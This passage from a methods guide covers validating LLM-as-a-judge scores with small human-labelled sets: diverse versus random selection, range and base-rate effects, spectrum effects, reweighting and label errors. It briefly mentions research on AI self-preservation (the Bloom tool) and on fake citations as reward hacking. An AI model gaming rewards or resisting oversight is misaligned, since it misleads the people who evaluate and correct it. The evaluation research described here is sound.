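The last column is largest for 7, so the three picks are 0, 15 and 7. Farthest-first aims to leave no item far from a pick. Here the item farthest from its nearest pick is 2, at a distance of 2 from 0. The k-means picks do better, since every item is within 1 of a pick. Farthest-first does not always find the best set, but its largest distance from an item to the nearest pick is never more than twice the smallest possible.

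Both methods took one point from each of the three groups. Three points picked at random would cover all three groups 30% of the time and would leave out the point 15 half the time.

Because farthest-first seeks this coverage, it tends to pick outliers. It picks the point at 15 whichever point it starts from, so one sixth of the pool gets a third of the labels. That label is useful if 15 is an unusual kind of question, but wasted if it is a garbled file or an answer in the wrong language. In a large pool, farthest-first can pick many outliers before it returns to ordinary answers. K-means is less prone to this, because it gives an outlier its own cluster only when that lowers the sum more than splitting a large group would.

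A third approach is to minimise the total similarity across all pairs of picks. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) used it in *SPEED-Bench* to choose 80 prompts in each of 11 categories for testing a technique that speeds up text generation. Their algorithm starts with a random prompt, keeps adding the one with the lowest total similarity to those already picked, and then swaps prompts for as long as a swap lowers the total. They report that their picks are less similar to one another than random ones. This shows that the algorithm does what it was designed to do, but not that the benchmark gives better measurements.

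On the line, the equivalent is to maximise the total distance between every pair of picks. Picking 0, 7 and 15 gives 7 + 8 + 15 = 30. Picking 0, 1 and 15 also gives 1 + 14 + 15 = 30, although 0 and 1 are almost the same and nothing represents the middle.

### Diverse in what respect?

Whether a set of items is diverse depends on the features chosen to compare them. An embedding that captures topic will spread the picks over medicine, law and sport, but every error in them might still be obvious. The team in the example also wanted subtle errors, and people have to read the answers to find those.

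Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate three things that people mean by diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a collection, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. For each property, they built series of five collections, with 10,000 items in each collection, in which only that property increased. They checked whether each measure put the five collections in the right order. One version of the test used artificial points and the other used sentences from Wikipedia.

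No measure responded to one property alone. On the artificial points, six measures ordered the collections almost perfectly for all three properties, with average Spearman correlations of at least 0.9, but none did so on Wikipedia sentences. The popular Mean Pairwise Distance is the average distance between two items, so it has the weakness shown in the 0, 1, 15 example. Its correlation on the sentences was about half what it had been on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. Graph Entropy, which first builds a network linking the items, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88.

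The results also depended on the embedding. As the researchers had expected, the measures could not detect differences in subject matter when the embedding captured writing style. Some measures also worked better with one meaning-based embedding than with another. A study that calls its validation set diverse should therefore name the features on which its items differ, rather than rely on a single diversity score.

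Gusev and Zaytsev used artificial data to test how much the features matter to selection. The task was to choose a few datasets that rank models in the same order as a full collection does. When the features reflected how the models behaved, farthest-first selection had a 47% lower ranking error than random choice. When the researchers removed that relationship, the advantage shrank to 6%.

### Covering categories and finding failures

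In *Ordered Semantically Diverse Sampling for Textual Data*, Tiwari, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether these methods produce varied samples. They took 22 collections of texts that people had already sorted into categories, with 3 to 98 categories per collection. From each collection they drew 250 texts at random, hid the categories and had each method pick 18 texts. A pick counted as wasted if it repeated a category while other categories were still missing from the sample.

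Their own method finds the main directions in which the embeddings vary, and takes texts from both ends of each direction and from near the middle. The method has two versions, and the table shows how many more picks the other methods wasted than the better version. It gives results for a modern embedding from OpenAI and for a simple one based on word counts.

| Method | OpenAI embedding | Word counts |
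|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% more | 6% more |
| k-means clustering | 21% more | 16% more |
| Farthest-first | 17% more | 61% more |
| Repeatedly taking the two most distant texts | 24% more | 7% more |
| k-means after simplifying the embedding | 8% more | 6% more |

Both standard methods did worse than random choice with either embedding. The k-means version took three texts from each of six clusters, including the one farthest from the cluster's centre, so taking one text from each of 18 clusters might have done better. Farthest-first did especially badly with word counts, where a text with unusual vocabulary can be far from all the others without belonging to a new category. Tiwari and colleagues also cite earlier work that found random sampling very hard to beat on collections without outliers.

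Diverse selection has a better record at finding failures. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's input. They ran the inputs in different orders and scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures turned up. A random order scores about 50. A farthest-first order raised the score by 7 points on average when distance was measured by how well two inputs compress together. On one navigation task the score rose from 48 to 83, but on a logic task it fell from 50 to 36. Two other distance measures gave no significant gain.

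Yoon and colleagues also changed the usual algorithm to measure distance only from inputs that the system had handled correctly. This let the search stay near a failure and find more like it, whereas a search for diversity alone would have moved away. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) also found that diversity can conflict with finding failures. The version of its search that ignored diversity tended to find more failures than the versions that aimed for it.

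Diverse selection should therefore help a team find its judge's mistakes somewhat, though not on every task. Neither kind of test measured how well a small sample estimates the judge's true agreement with people.

### Choosing items that rank models

Much of the evidence for choosing items deliberately rather than at random comes from work on shrinking large benchmarks. Running a model on a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for a small subset of questions that gives nearly the same scores or ranking. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect earlier models' scores on every question, choose the questions that best predict a model's total, and fit a formula that estimates a new model's total from those questions. Bowyer et al. warn against using their own subsets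 on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such a model might pass or fail every question in the subset.

Random selection is a strong competitor to picking for diversity. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, estimates from random subsets differed from a model's full score by 3.47 percentage points, averaged over several subset sizes. The difference was 6.52 points for Anchor Points, which clusters questions by earlier models' scores and keeps one per cluster. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that Anchor Points improved a great deal when they replaced its weighted average with a fitted formula, so some of its error comes from how it calculates a score from the chosen questions.

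Ling and colleagues also explain why random choice works well on average but occasionally fails badly. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a random subset that happens to be easy is easy for all of them, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that researchers fix one subset and reuse it for every model, so the luck of a single draw matters. Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.47 points to 2.92.

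Diversity helps in some of these studies. *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that farthest-first selection tracked models' average ranks better than random selection, even when it used a tenth as many items. Gusev and Zaytsev chose between 2 and 20 whole datasets, in 200 trials for each of three fields, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full collection. The figures below are Spearman correlations averaged over all subset sizes.

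| Field | Random choice | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying time series (112 datasets, 35 methods) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Language tasks (57 datasets, 31 models) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommending products (30 datasets, 9 models) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The gains are modest, and the comparison favours farthest-first, because each figure uses whichever features and distance suited it best.

None of this shows that a subset is good for validating a judge. Items that help to rank models are those on which the models differ, but testing a judge requires items on which it might disagree with people. If all five chatbots invent the same court case, the item is useless for ranking them but is still a good test of whether the judge notices the invention.

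Selecting items with the help of a metric can even hide that metric's faults. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) looks for ways to rank translation and summarisation systems with fewer human labels. One method picks the items on which an automatic metric's scores vary most across systems, and another picks those on which the systems' outputs differ most. The best methods needed about 70% as many human labels as random selection to reach the same ranking. This approach is sensible for ranking systems. But if a judge overlooked the invented court case in all five answers and so gave them the same score, a team selecting by score variation would never show that item to people.

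### Tests on agreement with people

Two studies measured what a validation study needs, namely how close a small labelled sample comes to the agreement on the full collection.

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied relevance judgements, which are grades for how well a document answers a search query. Three language models graded documents that people had already graded. For each model, the researchers grouped the documents into strata by the grade the model gave. They repeatedly picked a stratum, with probability proportional to its size, and drew a random document from it. After each draw they recalculated the agreement between the model's grades and the human ones, using formulas for stratified samples, and stopped when the margin of error fell to 0.05. The table compares the number of human labels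 this took with the number that simple random sampling needed.

| Collection | Average size of the model's error | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 22–29% fewer | 2–20% fewer |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 45–51% fewer | 15% fewer |
| TREC Robust 2004 | 25–76% fewer | 34–59% more |

Also using the model's confidence in its grade reduced the number of labels the most. For one model on the 2004 collection, the number fell from 824 to 115, a reduction of about 85%.

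Stratifying worked badly for kappa on the same collection. More than 85% of the documents fell into a single stratum, and the formula for kappa needs a good number of labels from every stratum, however small. The estimates were also inaccurate. For one model, the stratified estimates averaged 0.130 when the true kappa was 0.211, an error larger than the promised margin. Stratifying by the judge's verdict can therefore save a lot of labelling or make matters worse, depending on the statistic and on how lopsided the verdicts are. Every sample in this study had more than a hundred labels, so it provides little evidence about sets of 40.

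Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, studied samples of 5 to 50. Their method relies on the fact that a team can run several language models as judges on the whole collection at little cost, even when it can afford human labels for only a few items. It has five steps:

1. Score every item in the collection with the judge under test and with several other language models.
2. Calculate how well the judge agrees with each of the other models over the whole collection, and average the results.
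3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can label, and calculate the same average for each.
4. Keep the subset whose average is closest to that of the whole collection.
5. Have people label that subset, and report the judge's agreement with them.

Suppose the judge's average correlation with the other models is 0.62 over the whole collection. One subset gives 0.45, another 0.78 and a third 0.61. The team labels the third because the first understates the judge's agreement with the other models and the second overstates it. The method assumes that a subset that distorts the judge's agreement with other models also tends to distort its agreement with people.

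Unell and colleagues tested this on stories, summaries and medical texts that people had already rated. They tested five judges on each of 15 sets of human ratings, with 300 items per set, which made 75 combinations. They ran 40 trials for each combination and sample size. Averaged over four measures of agreement, the error was 18.7% lower than with random selection. The reduction was 21.0% for Spearman's correlation but only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Matching the error of random selection took 32.5% fewer labels on average. In one medical example, 25 labels gave the same error as 50 randomly selected ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour for an expert, that saves $1,041.67.

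But a team runs its validation study only once, and the method is much less likely to help in a single trial than these averages suggest. The ranges below cover the four measures of agreement.

| Human labels | Combinations with a lower average error than random | Single trials with a lower error than random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85–100% | 57–64% |
| 20 | 73–96% | 51–56% |
| 40 | 65–84% | 47–53% |

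With 40 labels, the method beats a random sample about as often as it loses to one. Its average error is still lower in most combinations, so its wins must be larger than its losses. This fits what Ling and colleagues found in benchmarks, where most random subsets are fine and choosing among them helps by avoiding the rare bad one.

The method also gives up unbiased estimates, whose errors would average out to zero over many repeated samples. Random sampling guarantees this property for a simple percentage and roughly achieves it for a correlation. Unell and colleagues gave it up deliberately, arguing that an unbiased estimate from very few labels can vary too much to be useful. The usual confidence intervals assume a random sample, so a team can't simply attach one to the method's result.

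*Metric Match* selects a typical sample rather than a diverse one, unlike farthest-first, which selects extremes. It will therefore not find more rare failures than random selection does. It beat both a version of stratified sampling that spread the picks evenly over the judge's scores and random samples that the researchers had corrected with the other models' scores.

The researchers can't predict how much the method will help on a new task, and on some of their own tasks it did worse than random selection. They suspect that its central assumption failed there. It could fail, for instance, if language models share a weakness, such as accepting confident but invented citations. On a subset full of such citations, the models would mostly agree with each other and disagree with people, and the researchers couldn't detect this from the models' scores alone.

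## What can a deliberately diverse set say about ordinary cases?

A deliberately diverse set of 40 labelled answers can help a team find where its judge fails, but it can give a misleading estimate of how often the judge is right in everyday use. The set includes a few answers of every kind, so a weakness on any kind has a chance to show. However, this makes rare kinds more common than they are in everyday use, and estimating everyday accuracy requires the everyday mix. The judge's accuracy on the diverse set can therefore be much higher or much lower than its accuracy in practice.

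### A wider range of quality raises the correlation

Suppose a judge's marks correlate at 0.6 with people's marks on ordinary answers, most of them middling. To add variety, the team replaces many of the middling answers with very good and very bad ones, until the standard deviation of people's marks is 1.5 times as large. The correlation on the new set will be about 0.75, although the judge has not changed.

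A correlation of 0.6 means that differences in people's marks account for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the judge's marks, and the other 64% is noise. Widening the spread by half multiplies the first part by 1.5², which gives 0.81, and leaves the noise at 0.64. People's marks now account for 0.81 / 1.45 = 56% of the variation, and the square root of 0.56 is 0.75. In general, if the spread grows by a factor u, a correlation r becomes

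r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

Doubling the spread raises the correlation to 0.83, and halving it lowers the correlation to 0.35. A team that requires a correlation of at least 0.7 would reject this judge on ordinary answers but accept it on the varied set.

The formula applies to Pearson correlation. It requires that the judge's marks have a linear relationship with people's marks, that the noise is equally large at every level of quality, and that the team chose the answers by quality alone. Spearman's correlation usually changes in the same direction, but the formula estimates the size of that change only roughly.

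*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, such as self-preservation, and uses a judge to score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The team compared judges on a varied set of this kind, with 40 hand-labelled transcripts covering 12 behaviours and several types of interaction. The best judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the hand labels. If the scores in a typical run of the tool were only two thirds as spread out, the formula would give a correlation of roughly 0.75 for that run.

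How a team selects items determines whether the selection widens the range of scores. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, picked 300 of 2,500 responses for human rating, partly by whether the judges' scores fell in the lowest, middle or highest third. Contreras warns that agreement was measured on a deliberately varied range of scores, but taking equal numbers from each third should change the spread little, because each third already holds a third of the responses. Large distortions come from taking equal numbers from each part of the scale when most ordinary responses fall in one part.

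A narrow range has the opposite effect. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge usually scored within one point of the average human mark on a five-point scale. But where the judge and people both gave marks near the top, there was little variation left to rank. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) tested sound-quality metrics on recordings divided into two or four bands by human rating, and the correlations within a band differed markedly from those on the full collection. Dai and colleagues report the same effect for whole systems, with the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement falling to nearly zero among summarisation systems with close scores.

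Outliers can have an even stronger effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) shows that a translation system far worse than the rest can give a metric a high Pearson correlation, even when the metric ranks the other systems badly. Farthest-first selection carries a similar risk because it tends to pick outliers. In a small set, one garbled answer can raise the correlation considerably if both the judge and people give it the lowest mark.

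A team can guard against the range effect by also reporting the average difference between the judge's marks and people's marks. This difference does not depend on the spread of the items if the noise is the same at every level and the judge is not systematically harsh or lenient at one end. Medical laboratories also avoid the problem when they fit a line to widely spread specimens, because a wider spread does not change the expected slope.

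### Balanced classes raise precision

For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, adding positive items is the equivalent of widening the range. The judge in the running example has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On a set where half the answers contain an invented fact, its precision is also 90%. Suppose that only 1% of answers in everyday use contain one. Of 10,000 answers, 100 have an invented fact, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean answers. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, so its precision is 8%.

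| Share of answers with an invented fact | Accuracy | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 90% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 |

Accuracy stays the same only because this judge is equally accurate on both classes. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises as invented facts become rarer.

If the team knows the base rate, p, it can calculate the precision to expect in use:

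precision = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

Without the base rate in ordinary cases, you can't use the labelled set to work out how likely a positive result from the metric is to be correct. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. When researchers don't know the size of the population their subjects came from, they can't work out how likely a person with a positive test is to have the disease.

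Even with a known base rate, a small set leaves precision very uncertain. In the running example, the interval for the judge's specificity is 74% to 97%. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, that gives a precision of about 3% to 21%.

### Easy and hard cases change sensitivity itself

The formula for precision works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in everyday use as on the labelled set. Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of error, so it changes with their mix. Suppose a judge catches 95% of obvious inventions and 55% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 75% on a set with equal numbers of each. In everyday use, it would be 91% if one invention in ten were subtle, and 63% if eight in ten were.

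Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain its cause in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Doctors define many diseases by a cutoff on a continuum, such as blood sugar. Every test has some error, and a small error is enough to put a patient near the cutoff on the wrong side. A test therefore does better in a study with few borderline patients.

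Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect directly, using blood samples from 856 participants in a population study in the Bavarian county of Tirschenreuth. Their standard was a laboratory procedure that measures how well a person's antibodies stop the virus from infecting cells, and they counted values of 20 or more as positive. They then removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, which left 615 clear-cut cases, and recalculated each antibody test's accuracy. They had fixed these limits in advance and ran the analysis only once.

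| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

The share of positive people that the YHLO test missed fell from about 15% to 4%. Specificity hardly changed because it had little room to rise. The results on clear-cut samples were close to the test makers' published figures. Early in the pandemic, developers mostly had blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and blood taken before the virus existed.

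The spectrum effect adds to the effect of the base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, so about 96% of its positive results are correct. In a family doctor's practice, where 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. But in the general population the test's sensitivity is only 72% and its specificity 92%, so only 50% of positive results are correct. The lower base rate explains the drop from 96% to 78%, and the harder mix of patients explains the rest.

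Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a team can correct for a labelled set whose base rate differs from the one in use, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. They consider this plausible because the team uses the same judge with the same instructions in both. In medicine, a similar assumption doesn't always hold. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in about a third of which sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was.

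AI judges show a similar pattern on borderline cases. Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores in their 40 transcripts into low, medium and high, and their best judge agreed with people most consistently on the low and high scores. Some of the few serious disagreements involved borderline behaviour, and others involved highly technical transcripts. The judge's agreement with people on another collection will therefore depend on how many transcripts have medium scores. Gupta and colleagues care more about the extremes because they usually report the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

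A diverse set can make a metric look better or worse than it would on ordinary cases. Picking very good and very bad answers leaves out the borderline ones, which makes the metric look better. Searching for subtle errors, or for answers on which several judges disagree, makes it look worse. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some researchers prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the figure from a narrow group is correct for that group. The error comes from applying it to another group.

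### Weighting the items back

If the team selected its items by chance, it can undo the distortion by weighting each item by one divided by its probability of selection (inverse-probability weighting). Suppose a pool contains 900 general answers and 100 legal ones, and the team draws 20 at random from each group.

| Group | In the pool | Labelled | Selection probability | Weight | Judge correct |
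|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 20 | 20 / 900 | 45 | 19 |
| Legal | 100 | 20 | 20 / 100 | 5 | 13 |

The judge is right on 32 of the 40 labelled answers, or 80%. With the weights, its estimated accuracy on the pool is (19 × 45 + 13 × 5) / 1,000 = 92%. The unweighted figure is too low because legal answers, which the judge gets wrong more often, make up half the sample but only a tenth of the pool.

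The method works because each general answer has a one in 45 chance of selection and counts as 45 answers when selected. Over many repeated samples, it counts as one answer on average, as does each legal answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves this for any division into groups and any split of the labels, as long as the team draws at random within each group and takes at least one item from each. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the same weights give unbiased estimates of average human ratings when some groups receive far more than their share of the labels. Merlo and colleagues warn that applying a formula for simple random samples to a stratified sample can give biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals.

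Einhauser and colleagues also used such weights. They included nearly everyone with a positive result on any of three antibody tests but only 426 of about 3,750 people with no positive result, so each of those 426 stood for about nine people.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the second check of the citation pipeline used 150 citations drawn from four strata. The pipeline was right on 43 of the 45 citations where the judge had overruled a database check in the citation's favour, and on 48 of the 60 it had called fabricated. It was right on only 12 of the 20 that the database check had accepted and the judge had never examined. Weighted by stratum size, overall accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. The author warns against treating this as a decline from the 96% in the first check, because the two sets came from different collections and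 the second followed a stricter labelling procedure.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the example with legal answers, one more error on a general answer would lower the estimate by 4.5 points, while one more error on a legal answer would lower it by only half a point. The problem is much worse for sensitivity when errors are rare. In the earlier pool of 2,000 answers, the judge flags 36 of the 40 answers with an invented fact and 196 clean ones. The team labels 20 of the 232 flagged answers and 20 of the 1,768 unflagged ones, with weights of 11.6 and 88.4. If people find invented facts in three of the labelled flagged answers and none of the unflagged ones, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they also find one in an unflagged answer, the estimate is 3 × 11.6 / (3 × 11.6 + 88.4) = 28%. The true value is 90%, so a single label changes the estimate from 10 points too high to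 about 62 points too low.

Weighting can't make a set represent the whole pool if the team picked it by hand or by farthest-first selection. From a given starting point, farthest-first always picks the same items (apart from ties). Those items have a selection probability of 1 and all the others have a probability of 0, and no weight on the chosen items can account for items that had no chance of selection. Starting from a random item hardly helps. In a pool of 2,000, a typical answer might enter the set only when it is the starting point, which gives it a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a weight of 2,000. The other 39 answers would be nearly the same each time, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the one random answer.

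The team can get both variety and known selection probabilities by clustering the answers and drawing at random within each cluster, instead of taking the answer nearest its centre. Two answers from each of 20 clusters make a varied set of 40, and each answer's weight is half the size of its cluster. Two per cluster are better than one because the team can calculate a confidence interval only if it sees how answers within a cluster differ.

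If the set has already been picked by hand, the team can apply a weaker fix by weighting the answers by topic. For example, if a tenth of everyday answers are about law, the team can give the legal answers in its set a tenth of the total weight. This corrects the mix of topics, but it works only if the hand-picked legal answers are typical of legal answers in general.

### One random part and one chosen part

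A team that wants both to estimate the judge's accuracy and to look for failures can split its labels between the two. Suppose it picks 15 answers from the pool of 2,000 because they look difficult, and draws another 25 at random from the remaining 1,985. The judge is right on 8 of the 15 and 23 of the 25. Combining the two sets gives 31 of 40, or 78%, which is not a good estimate of accuracy on either everyday or difficult answers. The random set alone gives 92%, with a Wilson interval from 75% to 98%, only a little wider than the interval from 40 random answers.

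The estimate can also include the chosen answers, each with a weight of 1, because each was certain to be in the set and represents only itself. Each random answer has a weight of 1,985 / 25 = 79.4. The weighted accuracy is (23 × 79.4 + 8) / 2,000, which still rounds to 92%. The seven errors on the 15 difficult answers barely change it because those answers make up less than 1% of the pool.

The chosen part is still useful, because 25 random answers are even more likely than 40 to miss a rare kind. Dubois and colleagues say a validation set should cover every category that the scanner can assign, cases near the threshold and cases where the scanner reported low confidence. They also recommend reviewing cases that the scanner did not flag, since reviewing only its detections can't reveal what it missed. The team should report results on the chosen cases as counts by kind, for example "missed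 three of five altered quotations", and leave them out of any unweighted average.

The team also needs the random part if it later wants to correct the judge's scores with prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo points out requires randomly chosen labels.

### When a varied set is the harder test

Researchers have good reason to choose varied items, because a varied set can expose a judge that does well on ordinary answers by relying on a shortcut. Arawjo describes an invented judge that rewards length, with a correlation of 0.43 between its scores and answer length. If longer answers in the pool also tend to be better, this judge will agree fairly well with people on a random sample. It will do much worse on a set that includes excellent short answers and poor long ones. Agreement with people across different topics, lengths and writing styles is therefore a harder test for a judge than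 agreement on 40 similar answers.

However, this defence applies only to variety in features that should not affect the verdict. Variety in quality makes the test easier, because excellent answers are easy to tell from terrible ones. A set that varies in topic and length but has the same mix of quality as everyday answers is a demanding test. If most of its answers are instead excellent or terrible, the test may be easier than everyday use, and the correlation alone won't show whether the variety in topic and length or the variety in quality had the larger effect.

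The defence also supports claims about the whole set more strongly than claims about each kind of case. Forty transcripts over 12 behaviours leave three or four for each. A judge that is right on all three transcripts of one kind could still be wrong on up to 63% of that kind. High agreement over the whole set makes it unlikely that the judge fails on most behaviours, but the judge could still fail on one or two.

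Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If the judge misses an altered quotation in a hand-picked answer, it has that weakness regardless of how the team chose the answer. A high score on hand-picked answers is evidence of everyday accuracy only if everyday answers are no harder for the judge, and the team can't check this without labelling a random sample of them.

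## What if the human labels are wrong or disputed?

When we compare a judge with human labels, we count every disagreement as the judge's mistake, but sometimes the label is wrong. People get tired, misread instructions or miss details. Some answers also have more than one reasonable label, so two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake.

### Random label errors lower agreement

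Suppose a judge marks 95% of answers correctly on a yes-or-no question, and the human labellers mark 90% correctly. Of 1,000 answers, 900 have a correct label, and the judge matches 95% of those, or 855. The other 100 have a wrong label, which the judge matches only when it is also wrong, on 5 of them. It therefore matches 860 labels and appears to be 86% accurate. Even a perfect judge would appear to be only 90% accurate. A team that requires 90% would reject the first judge, even though that judge makes half as many mistakes as the human labellers.

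If the team knows the labels' error rate, e, it can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e).

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar correction for a grading model tested on machine-made labels. The correction estimates the model's accuracy against human labels from how often the machine-made and human labels agree. Both corrections assume that the metric's or grading model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels.

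Labelling errors lower the judge's apparent sensitivity more than its apparent accuracy. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 answers contain an invented fact, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. People correctly mark 225 of the 250 bad answers and wrongly mark 75 of the 750 clean ones. The judge flags about 218 of these 300, so its sensitivity appears to be 73%. At the same labelling error rates, if only one answer in ten contained an invented fact, half of the positive labels would be wrong and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 50%.

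In a set of 40 answers, two wrong labels can move accuracy by five points. The judge in the running example disagrees with people on four answers. If people were wrong on two of those, correcting the labels raises the judge's accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the two wrong labels are on answers where the judge and people agreed, correcting them lowers its accuracy to 85%. If both the judge and people missed an invented fact in those two answers, sensitivity also falls, from 9 out of 10 to 9 out of 12, or 75%.

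Rereading only the items on which the judge and the human labels disagree can only raise the measured agreement. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with chatbots, annotators reviewed the cases on which they had disagreed with the judge. They saw the judge's label and explanation, and accepted many of the labels they had first disagreed with. The researchers used this review to describe ambiguous cases and warned against treating it as an independent measure of agreement. A fairer review would include some answers on which the judge and the annotators had agreed, and would hide the judge's labels.

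### Shared errors raise agreement

The 86% figure depends on people and the judge making mistakes independently. If all of the judge's mistakes fall on answers that people also mislabelled, the two agree on 95% of answers: the 90% that people got right and the 5% that both got wrong. If their mistakes never coincide, they agree on 85%. A team that observes 86% agreement and knows that 90% of its labels are correct, but not how the errors overlap, can conclude only that the judge's true accuracy is between 76% and 96%.

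The human labellers and the metric are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the same answers can mislead both. For example, a tired reader and a language model may both miss that an answer has changed one digit in a long table of figures.

Adding a second judge does not solve the problem, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, starts from the observation that judges with the same model family, training data or instructions tend to make similar mistakes. Under this method, agreement between the judges and a label may mean that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

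Disagreement between judges can help show which human labels are likely to be disputed. In one setting in *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. A team that can collect a few extra human labels could therefore use most of them on answers its judges disagree about. It would still need some for answers the judges agree on, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

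### How closely people agree with each other

A second labeller gives the team some idea of how reliable its labels are. If two people each mislabel a share e of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e). If each mislabels 10% of items, they agree on 82%. A judge that is right 95% of the time would agree with each of them on 86% of items, more often than they agree with each other. It is therefore hard to interpret how often the judge agrees with people without knowing how often people agree with each other.

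*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for evaluating AI agents on reasoning tasks, includes a judge that labels the kinds of error in an agent's work. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses a judge to classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. In both studies, and in *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Study | People with each other | Judge with people |
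|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | 86.8%, kappa 0.47 | 88.0%, kappa 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, outcome of the disputed claim | kappa 0.54 | kappa 0.52 |

If people's errors were independent and equally frequent, the figures for *EUDAIMONIA* imply that each person mislabelled about 6% of the items. Correcting for this raises the judge's accuracy from 86.7% to about 92%. However, agreement among people was measured on only 90 items and has a Wilson interval of 81% to 94%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the judge's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 97%.

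*AlphaDiana* averages the judge's agreement with two annotators, but the judge agreed with one on 84.5% of decisions and with the other on 91.5%. If the researchers had hired only one of them, the judge would have looked noticeably better or worse, with no sign that the choice of annotator was the reason.

### Getting better labels

Labellers need written criteria that cover the difficult cases. Labellers for *CulturalRiddles* agreed well on scores but reached a kappa of only 0.41 on 13 types of error, mostly because the guideline left room for interpretation, for instance about when an answer deserved partial credit. In the running example, the source might say that "dozens" of people attended a meeting and the answer that "about fifty" did. The team has to decide in advance whether this counts as an invented fact.

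The labellers should also work without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a language model's suggestions influence people who label quotations. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the quotations without suggestions, and on 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. If a judge matched the labels made with suggestions, that agreement would partly reflect the language model's suggestions.

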